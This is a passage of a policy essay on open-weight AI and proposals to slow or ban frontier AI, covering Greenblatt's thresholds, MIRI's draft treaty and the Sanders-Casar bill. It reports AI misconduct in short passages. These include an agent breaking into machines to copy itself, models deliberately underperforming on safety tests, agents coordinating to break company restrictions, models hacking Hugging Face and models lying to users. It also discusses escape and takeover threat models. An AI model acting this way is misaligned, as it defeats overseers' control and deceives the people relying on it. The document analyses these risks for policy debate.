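This threshold is very low, but nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of takeover or be sure of its direction. Greenblatt accepts that open models could also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the risk of takeover by 0.00125 percentage points more than the safety benefits lowered it, each year of release would cause another 100,000 deaths on average. Almost any policy could pass such an easy test if its supporters could plausibly explain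 how it might prevent extinction.

The sum also treats all deaths alike. It leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse and strengthen the case for release. It also leaves out the difference between exposing people to a fairly direct danger now and perhaps protecting more people later, which many would consider morally important. Nor does it account for whether the same benefits could be achieved with less harm. Greenblatt says the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, and that he probably wouldn't accept the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently.

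### Do safety researchers use the largest open models?

Greenblatt says the main benefit of open weights is that they enable safety research outside the AI companies. Researchers who have the weights can retrain a model however they like, study its internal activity and use a version that doesn't refuse requests. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover.

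A reader on LessWrong objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the strongest open models of the time. The examples the reader found mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed and publish small ones with little harm to safety research. Small models become dangerous later, and developers give up less by leaving biology out of their training data, since customers who want help with biology usually prefer a large model.

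Greenblatt answered that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, that models of this size could come close to the frontier, and that larger ones would become more useful as tools for working with them improved. But he agreed that the benefit was very uncertain and saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. The rest of his argument depends on the benefit being real, so this is a serious concession.

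Public awareness may be a stronger reason not to oppose open weights, since it doesn't require anyone to do research. Another LessWrong user hoped that open models close to the frontier would cause small catastrophes that alert people to the dangers of AI, but feared that the models might be too far behind to do even that.

### The verdict on gpt-oss

Greenblatt applied his reasoning to a real release in August 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism but save more lives in the long run. He supported it only tentatively because of the expected deaths. He also expected the release to help Redwood's own research.

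The guess is much lower than 100,000 partly because it includes only the deaths added by this one model. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss gave little more help with biology than other open models did, and Greenblatt thought it had only about a 25 percent chance of meeting OpenAI's threshold for high risk. He said the number of deaths would be larger if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as cautious. Critics of NTIA's marginal-risk approach worried about this kind of moving baseline. Greenblatt recognized the problem and wrote that the total risk from models this capable matters more if the aim is to avoid a race to the bottom.

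One reader thought the model posed almost no risk, because OpenAI had tuned it to do well on benchmarks and it made up too many facts to be very useful. Another, who had worked in a biology lab, thought nobody really knew how dangerous such models were, because written tests cannot measure manual skills like handling a pipette without contaminating a sample.

The release also tested a precaution Greenblatt had recommended in June, which was to leave dangerous virology out of the training data. He had hoped this would make open models two or three times less risky, even though a terrorist could put the material back through further training. OpenAI said it had filtered its data, but gpt-oss still did well on virology questions that good filtering should have made harder, and Greenblatt suspected the filtering had done very little. His other main recommendation was much stricter screening of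 DNA orders, which does not depend on the developer. He thought it could remove most of the risk from models at this level.

### When Greenblatt would change sides

Greenblatt's tolerance for open weights has limits. He thinks publishing them will probably be harmful once a model can do either of two things:

- **Speed up AI research significantly.** He suggests a threshold of about 1.5 times the normal pace of progress in algorithms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains the worry behind this: if AI can fully build its own successors, people may be more likely to lose control of it.
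- **Survive and spread by itself.** Such a model could obtain computing power, copy itself and adapt to new conditions without human help.

He is less certain, but also thinks release would probably be bad once models can greatly speed up the invention of new biological weapons, rather than just help amateurs make known ones. Publishing a less capable model could also be a mistake if studying it revealed an important training method that rivals didn't already have. But he might come to favor open release of very strong models if someone solved misalignment, depending on how bad the danger from biological weapons still was.

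There seems to be no public evidence that an open model had crossed either of the first two thresholds by early December 2026, but nobody appears to have carefully ruled it out. In August, Greenblatt said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* that AI could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that such researchers are not much help. He expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. Anthropic says its research is not yet twice as fast, but that doesn't rule out its best closed models having made it more than 1.5 times as fast. If they have, open models could do the same within months.

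Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a self-replication test in which an AI agent broke into another machine and copied itself there in about 37 percent of attempts, using some ready-made tools for the copying. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, which matters because a model may need to break into computers to run on them. An open model would also have an advantage over a closed one because it can download its own weights instead of stealing them. But copying itself once is much easier than paying for hardware and evading discovery for months.

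Greenblatt doesn't appear to have published a new view on open weights since his comments on gpt-oss. In 2025 he doubted that campaigning against open weights would be worthwhile even for models that passed his thresholds, because he expected large companies and governments to stop such releases for their own reasons. Meta's decision to keep its most capable models closed fits that expectation. Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay fits it less well, although hacking ability alone was not one of his thresholds.

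### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

In an August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also declined to take sides. He thinks open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run but would rather wait for this to become obvious than spend effort on a ban. His argument is mainly that it is too early to fight for one, whereas Greenblatt accepts deaths for the sake of a larger benefit.

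His first reason is that open models lag behind closed ones, by about six months in his estimate. (Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about four.) He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, including the large companies, so hobbyists with open models are not ruining a situation that was under control. If the companies solve alignment, their AI systems will have several months to warn people and prepare before open models become equally dangerous, and should keep an advantage afterward.

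In 2016, Alexander was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because he expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms that anyone could run and improve. Open models seemed less frightening to him once it became clear that frontier training takes enormous computing power, since most people who download a model cannot use it to build a better one. Connor Leahy, who also feared takeover, became more worried about open models over the same years.

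Alexander's second reason is political. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first small one. People who fear takeover should therefore save their influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. Takeover is such a danger because a superintelligent AI would hide until it was ready. Hacking with open models would give warning in time, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would then ban the models.

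He makes the same argument, less confidently, about bioterrorism. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-government biological attacks is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times deadlier, it will make them twice as deadly, and he expects the government to panic as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one. He says the best objection is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one between those two stages. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people anyway.

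But a ban imposed after the first attack can't take back the model that made it possible. Waiting is therefore fairly safe if each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but much less safe if the danger jumps suddenly. Such a jump could be very harmful in biology, where Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects defenses to take years even in the best case.

The political forecast is also uncertain. Some people saw the large number of software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the beginning of the harm that Alexander expected, yet no American ban seems to have followed. This is only a weak test of the forecast, because it was unclear how much open models had to do with the disclosures.

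Alexander believes that most AI safety organizations have quietly stayed neutral too, and he knew of none that made open weights a centerpiece of its activism. He says a few support policies that would happen to rule out open models. By contrast, Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) blames a coalition of foreign policy hawks and safety activists for trying to stop companies from running open models on their own computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about takeover, is not neutral. He writes in a heading in *AI #176 Part 2* that open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, and he points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that they cannot have a kill switch. Elmore's protest and MIRI's 2024 comment also show that people who fear takeover have never all been neutral.

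Alexander also has some sympathy for supporters of open weights. He thinks people who can own their AI may be freer than people who have to rent it on a company's terms, and that these supporters deserve a chance to show their approach can work.

### Stopping the frontier instead

A third writer, danielms, wants drastic restrictions on AI but does not want to ban open weights. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (November 2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, and proposes that governments stop frontier development. danielms argues that today's open models are not intelligent enough to start this process and cannot work by themselves for long enough, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. danielms thinks the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open models at AI research,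 and that this gap is probably widening even though the gap in hacking had been shrinking.

The author discloses working for a company that serves open models, so a ban would presumably hurt their employer. But the conclusion follows from the premises. If the danger comes from whoever is at the frontier, and open models are well behind it, then banning open models would not address the main danger.

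If the policy succeeded, however, the lag would not last, because open developers could catch up with the models the leading companies had built before stopping. A halt would therefore also have to cover open developers, including those in China, before they reached the same level. It could do so with a limit on capability or computing power that applied equally to open and closed models.

### Who would stop an open model that escaped control?

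All three writers rely to some extent on open models staying behind. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), whose author is not calling for a ban either, criticizes this assumption most sharply. It argues that people have "no plan at all" for many of the worst dangers from open models, because the usual safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights. Özcan and colleagues likewise think that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

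The author had raised the problem a year earlier, after asking AI safety researchers about it in 2024. Most were much less worried about losing control of open models than of models inside the leading companies, because they expected those companies to encounter any serious danger first. The author doubted that this would give enough warning. A company might not report what it had seen, and researchers had not agreed on how much evidence of scheming should raise an alarm. Even if one company raised the alarm, others might keep publishing weights. A model might also deliberately do badly on safety tests, as one of Greenblatt's readers feared, so that its developer would publish it without realizing how capable it was.

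People might also give an open model dangerous goals on purpose. In 2023 somebody used an early AI agent to build "ChaosGPT" and told it to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

One researcher who works on controlling AI replied that the world is better off if the most powerful developers keep their own systems under control, even while others run misaligned ones. The controlled systems can defend against the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources. Daniel Kokotajlo made a stronger version of this argument in the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, in which the same author criticized AI 2027, a forecast Kokotajlo co-wrote, for leaving out open models. Kokotajlo was not confident, but supposed that a minor lab might publish a model in 2028 as strong as the best one of early 2027. By then, he thought, an "army of superintelligences"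 would be working in the economy and the military. It would probably find any terrorists who used the open model to make a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it failed to stop them.

The critic answered that this defense seems to require watching everyone in the world who uses open models, within about two years. Even with the technology, no country could do this alone, because other governments would have to agree. The timing was also doubtful, because in February 2026 AI could already give some help with biological weapons, but the army of superintelligences did not exist.

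Kokotajlo's answer should also worry anyone who fears concentrated power. He finds open models tolerable because he assumes that a government or company will have far stronger AI than everyone else and use it to monitor them, which is close to what Forethought calls exclusive access. The critic shares the fear of concentrated power and values open models as one of the few checks on the leading companies. The critic says they do not support regulating open models today and wants researchers to look for alternatives before the risks become extreme, but admits that nobody has found a workable one.

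## Proposals to slow or ban frontier AI

Kokotajlo and the critic both assumed that someone would build superintelligent AI, and argued about whether everyone else could live with it safely. Some campaigners want nobody to build it. If they succeeded, no such system could escape human control, and no president or chief executive could use one to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A halt therefore seems to remove the need to choose between many developers and few. Most respondents to Vitalik Buterin's 2023 polls preferred delaying AI for everyone by ten years to giving anyone a head start.

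A halt still requires a choice about how far to centralize power, because somebody has to enforce it. The enforcer must find out who owns enough chips to train a dangerous model, decide which projects deserve an exception, and punish violators. The exceptions are especially risky. If every country stopped but one government laboratory could continue because it works on defense, that laboratory could have the only advanced AI in the world within a few years. MAGIC makes this kind of exception for its own researchers.

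### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, which urged the US government in 2024 to act on forecasts about open weights, has written the most detailed plan for a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

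Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ if the run further trains an existing model. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. A technical body created by the treaty could permit larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

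The limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so anyone secretly training on a group of chips too small to declare would make little progress.

This works only while training methods stay about as efficient as they are now. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, the rate MIRI gave in 2024, a developer would need 1/64 as much after four years, and the same sixteen chips could finish the training in about a month. Inspectors would then have to lower the limits and watch much smaller computers.

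Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. If the ban held, the limits on chips could stay where they were. But research is harder to police than chips, which are large, expensive and made in a few factories, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and some of the banned ideas would have harmless uses. The research ban is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, but without it the monitoring of computers would become more intrusive every year.

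The draft's designers thought that their plan would have been technically sufficient in November 2025 but that AI progress could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

### What the treaty would mean for open weights

The training limits would not take away the open models people already have. Llama 3.1 405B is far over the limit, so nobody could train an equivalent model under the treaty without an exception. Anyone with a copy could still run it, and could adapt it as long as they stayed below the limit on further training. New models, open or closed, would have to be small.

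The treaty is therefore neutral between open and closed models in one sense, but it would favor companies that already had strong closed models. A company with a model like Claude Mythos could continue to sell or withhold access to it, and nobody else could train a competitor. Its lead, which would last months in an ordinary market, could last as long as the treaty. Someone who fears concentrated power would want governments to require these companies to share access on fair terms. Publishing the weights would also end the advantage, but would give hackers the same model.

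Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wanted developers to build models that help discover new drugs, but asked whether they should publish models that might also help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he thought that publishing such models indefinitely could make the world unstable. He also said that "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks".

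This is close to MIRI's position in 2024, and shows that an organization can want to stop frontier AI without opposing open weights in general. Bourgon's example also shows why the rule is hard to apply. A single model may be good at designing both medicines and weapons, so few frontier models may pass. Bourgon wanted a framework for knowing who can train very powerful systems. People who fear a secret project by a company or an army could support that too.

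### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence nationwide. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had not become law by early December.

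The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on "precursor" traits.** The bill lists six characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and prohibits systems that have any of them.
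- **A pause on advanced AI.** According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would have a board of expert advisers and would work with the State Department on international agreements.

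*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the proposed law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A corporate death penalty usually means that the government dissolves the company. The summary compares the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

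The bill would cover many more developers than California's laws do. Its threshold for advanced AI is a tenth of California's, an amount of computation that cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices. Several companies that publish weights could cross it while still being far from the frontier.

### What would happen to published models

Developers could not publish new advanced models during the pause. After it ended, approving an open model would be more consequential than approving a closed one, because officials could not undo the release if they later found a fault. A cautious department would probably approve fewer open models.

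The ban on precursor traits could affect people who already have copies of a model. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits, and would punish reckless as well as intentional violations. One trait is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, so a university laboratory that keeps a copy for safety research could violate the ban. By contrast, California's SB 1047 put its duties on developers and did not cover people who only downloaded a model.

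The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The department could do this with a closed model in an American data center, but not with every copy of an open-weight model.

### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason argues that the bill would make today's frontier models illegal because of what later systems might do. The first trait the bill lists is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's argument relies partly on the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

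A defender could answer that automating AI research means doing all of it without people, which Greenblatt does not expect until around 2030. But a model would also have the trait if it *greatly accelerated* the research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI. If that is right, AI use alone raised the rate by more than 50 percent. Greenblatt suggested that publishing a model's weights would probably become harmful at about that speedup. It is uncertain whether a court would consider the research "greatly accelerated."

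The other traits in the reports on the bill make Reason's case easier.

| Precursor trait | Do existing models have it? |
|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | They accelerate it, but do not yet do all of it |
| Get around restrictions and hack into computers | Yes. OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face in July |
| Help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, to some extent. Anthropic could not rule out significant help from Claude Opus 4 in 2025 |
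| Deceive humans | Yes. Companies have released models that lied to users |
| Modify its own functions | Perhaps. A capable coding agent with a copy of its own weights could write a program to retrain them |

Since one trait is enough to make a model illegal, at least some of the leading models would probably be illegal. Some weaker ones might be too, because even a fairly simple chatbot can deceive someone. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right that the pause would not cover every system, because it has a size threshold, but the language Reason quotes on precursor traits is much broader.

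Reason also objects to banning a system for what it could do rather than for harm it has done, and better drafting would not answer that objection. The sponsors fear systems that humans cannot control, and the first serious failure of such a system might leave nobody able to pass a law. People who find this plausible will want to ban dangerous abilities in advance, while those who find it far-fetched will think the ban would send harmless people to prison.

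Casar has since suggested a narrower bill to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might even attract Republican support. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. A workable version would need to specify how much of the research AI may do and distinguish a company's use of a coding assistant from an AI system that runs the whole process.

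### Fear of oligarchs and of uncontrollable machines

Sanders and Casar connect the danger of losing control of AI to the wealth and power of the people building it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says their bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders also said there that the future of humanity should not be in the hands of a few Big Tech oligarchs. In March, he used similar words about billionaires making decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

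The sponsors' main evidence was about control of AI systems. They cited an incident, undiscovered by OpenAI for nearly two weeks, in which more than 1,000 of its agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor them. This last claim is slightly overstated, because Sam Altman said a July security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI decided by itself when to stop and resume, which is what the sponsors object to. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the complaint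 that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules.

Mozilla, Sanders and Casar all distrust powerful companies, but Mozilla supports open weights, while Sanders and Casar would put advanced AI under government control. Their definition of superintelligence reflects, to some extent, both the fear of misaligned AI and the fear of concentrated power. The September 3 summary included systems that could disempower humanity "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Read literally, this could cover an obedient AI that helps its owner stage a coup.

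The bill gives less protection against a coup by the government itself. The department would be in the cabinet, so its head would normally answer to the president. A president could use charters to reward friendly companies. A president could also abuse the rule for ending the pause by leaving positions in the department empty to keep private companies stopped. The government already shut down Anthropic's models in June with one unexplained letter, and this bill would add prison terms and the power to dissolve companies.

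Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill despite their employers' interests. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

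A larger group of AI employees had earlier asked for something milder. "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, four days after the letter on open weights, and had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

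In a letter, more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but wanted the means to impose one if it became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter warned that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

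OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It thought AI might someday speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace, and it wanted to work with other labs and the open-source community on tools for doing so. OpenAI had just signed the letter supporting open weights. The two positions are compatible if open developers stay behind the frontier and eventually accept the same limit, but they conflict if a developer outside the agreement, perhaps in China, keeps training and publishing stronger models.

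People who run AI companies need a government to help them slow down because they are in what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 and racing together at 2. A company that races while its rival slows gets 4, and the rival gets 1. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing down together to racing together.

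These invented numbers are based on the assumption that winning a race is worthwhile. A company that expected its own superintelligence to escape control would not value winning at 4, and might gladly stop if it could be sure its rivals had stopped. The main problem would then be a lack of trust, and better ways to verify what rivals are doing might be enough to solve it. If executives think they can control what they build, an agreement will also need penalties.

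### The antitrust lawsuit and the proposed waiver

AI companies could agree to slow down, but US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. The subscribers saw the companies' public support for slowing down as evidence, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026).

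Public statements alone look like a weak basis for the claim, because the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something, and executives can share an opinion without making a deal. Courts have also long protected competitors who jointly ask the government to change the law, so petitions like "Pacing the Frontier" are safer than a private agreement.

Private coordination would be legally riskier, even for good reasons. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their next models because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

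Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can probably share information about a dangerous flaw under existing law, but an agreement on when to stop training is much more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from a business group opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies what regulators are likely to tolerate, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who brought the September lawsuit. Only an exemption in law would reliably protect a slowdown agreement from such lawsuits.

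People who fear concentrated power have a good reason to dislike an antitrust exemption for safety meetings between AI companies. The leading companies could use the meetings to protect their lead, for example by agreeing that a cheaper rival's methods were too dangerous. The exemption could reduce this risk if it covered only tests, incidents and conditions for pausing, excluded prices and customers, and expired after a year or two. A government observer could attend the meetings. Smaller companies and open developers would also need seats, or they would hear about a new safety standard only after their competitors had written it.

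### Limiting the enforcer's power

An organization enforcing a complete halt would be less powerful than one running the only AGI project. It would have inspectors, records of chips and perhaps an army behind it, but no superintelligent workforce, so it would still depend on people who could refuse an illegal order. That check disappears if the enforcer is allowed to develop advanced AI itself, so the most useful safeguard is probably to apply the ban to the enforcer, its member governments and their armed forces. Any exception for safety research should require consent from several parties that distrust one another, and all of them should be able to inspect the resulting models.

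MIRI's proposed treaty includes part of this. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to distrust each other, so each would have a strong motive to check the other's compliance. These checks would also help Americans who fear their own government, because a president can dismiss an American inspector who finds a secret military project but cannot dismiss a Chinese inspector.

Mutual inspection would not help much if both governments wanted the same exception to the treaty, or if a leader used existing AI against opponents at home. Other countries would also have reason to worry. Abecassis, one of the treaty's designers, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to former enemies uniting against an urgent threat. Such a coalition might deter a small country from training a forbidden model, but it is less clear who could punish the United States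 or China, apart from each other.

The Sanders and Casar bill relies more on domestic institutions. Its advisory board would give scientists a say, but the president could ignore its advice. The bill could adapt Forethought's advice on overseeing companies by giving Congress and independent auditors their own access to the department's records. Courts could also review charters and model shutdown orders. Some secrecy would still be necessary, since publishing every inspection method would help people cheat.

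Technical tools could let inspectors enforce a treaty with less information. To confirm that a data center stayed below a computing limit, an inspector needs to know how much computation it did, but not what its customers wrote. If chips could report only the amount of computation, governments would have less opportunity to use the treaty for surveillance. This is one reason to develop such tools before an emergency, when officials would be more likely to demand access to everything.

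Someone also has to decide when development can resume. MIRI's halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end when a department was ready. Whoever is allowed to start first could gain the exclusive access that the halt had denied to everyone. Bengio's network of laboratories would be useful then, because several could restart together under the same limit and check one another's work.
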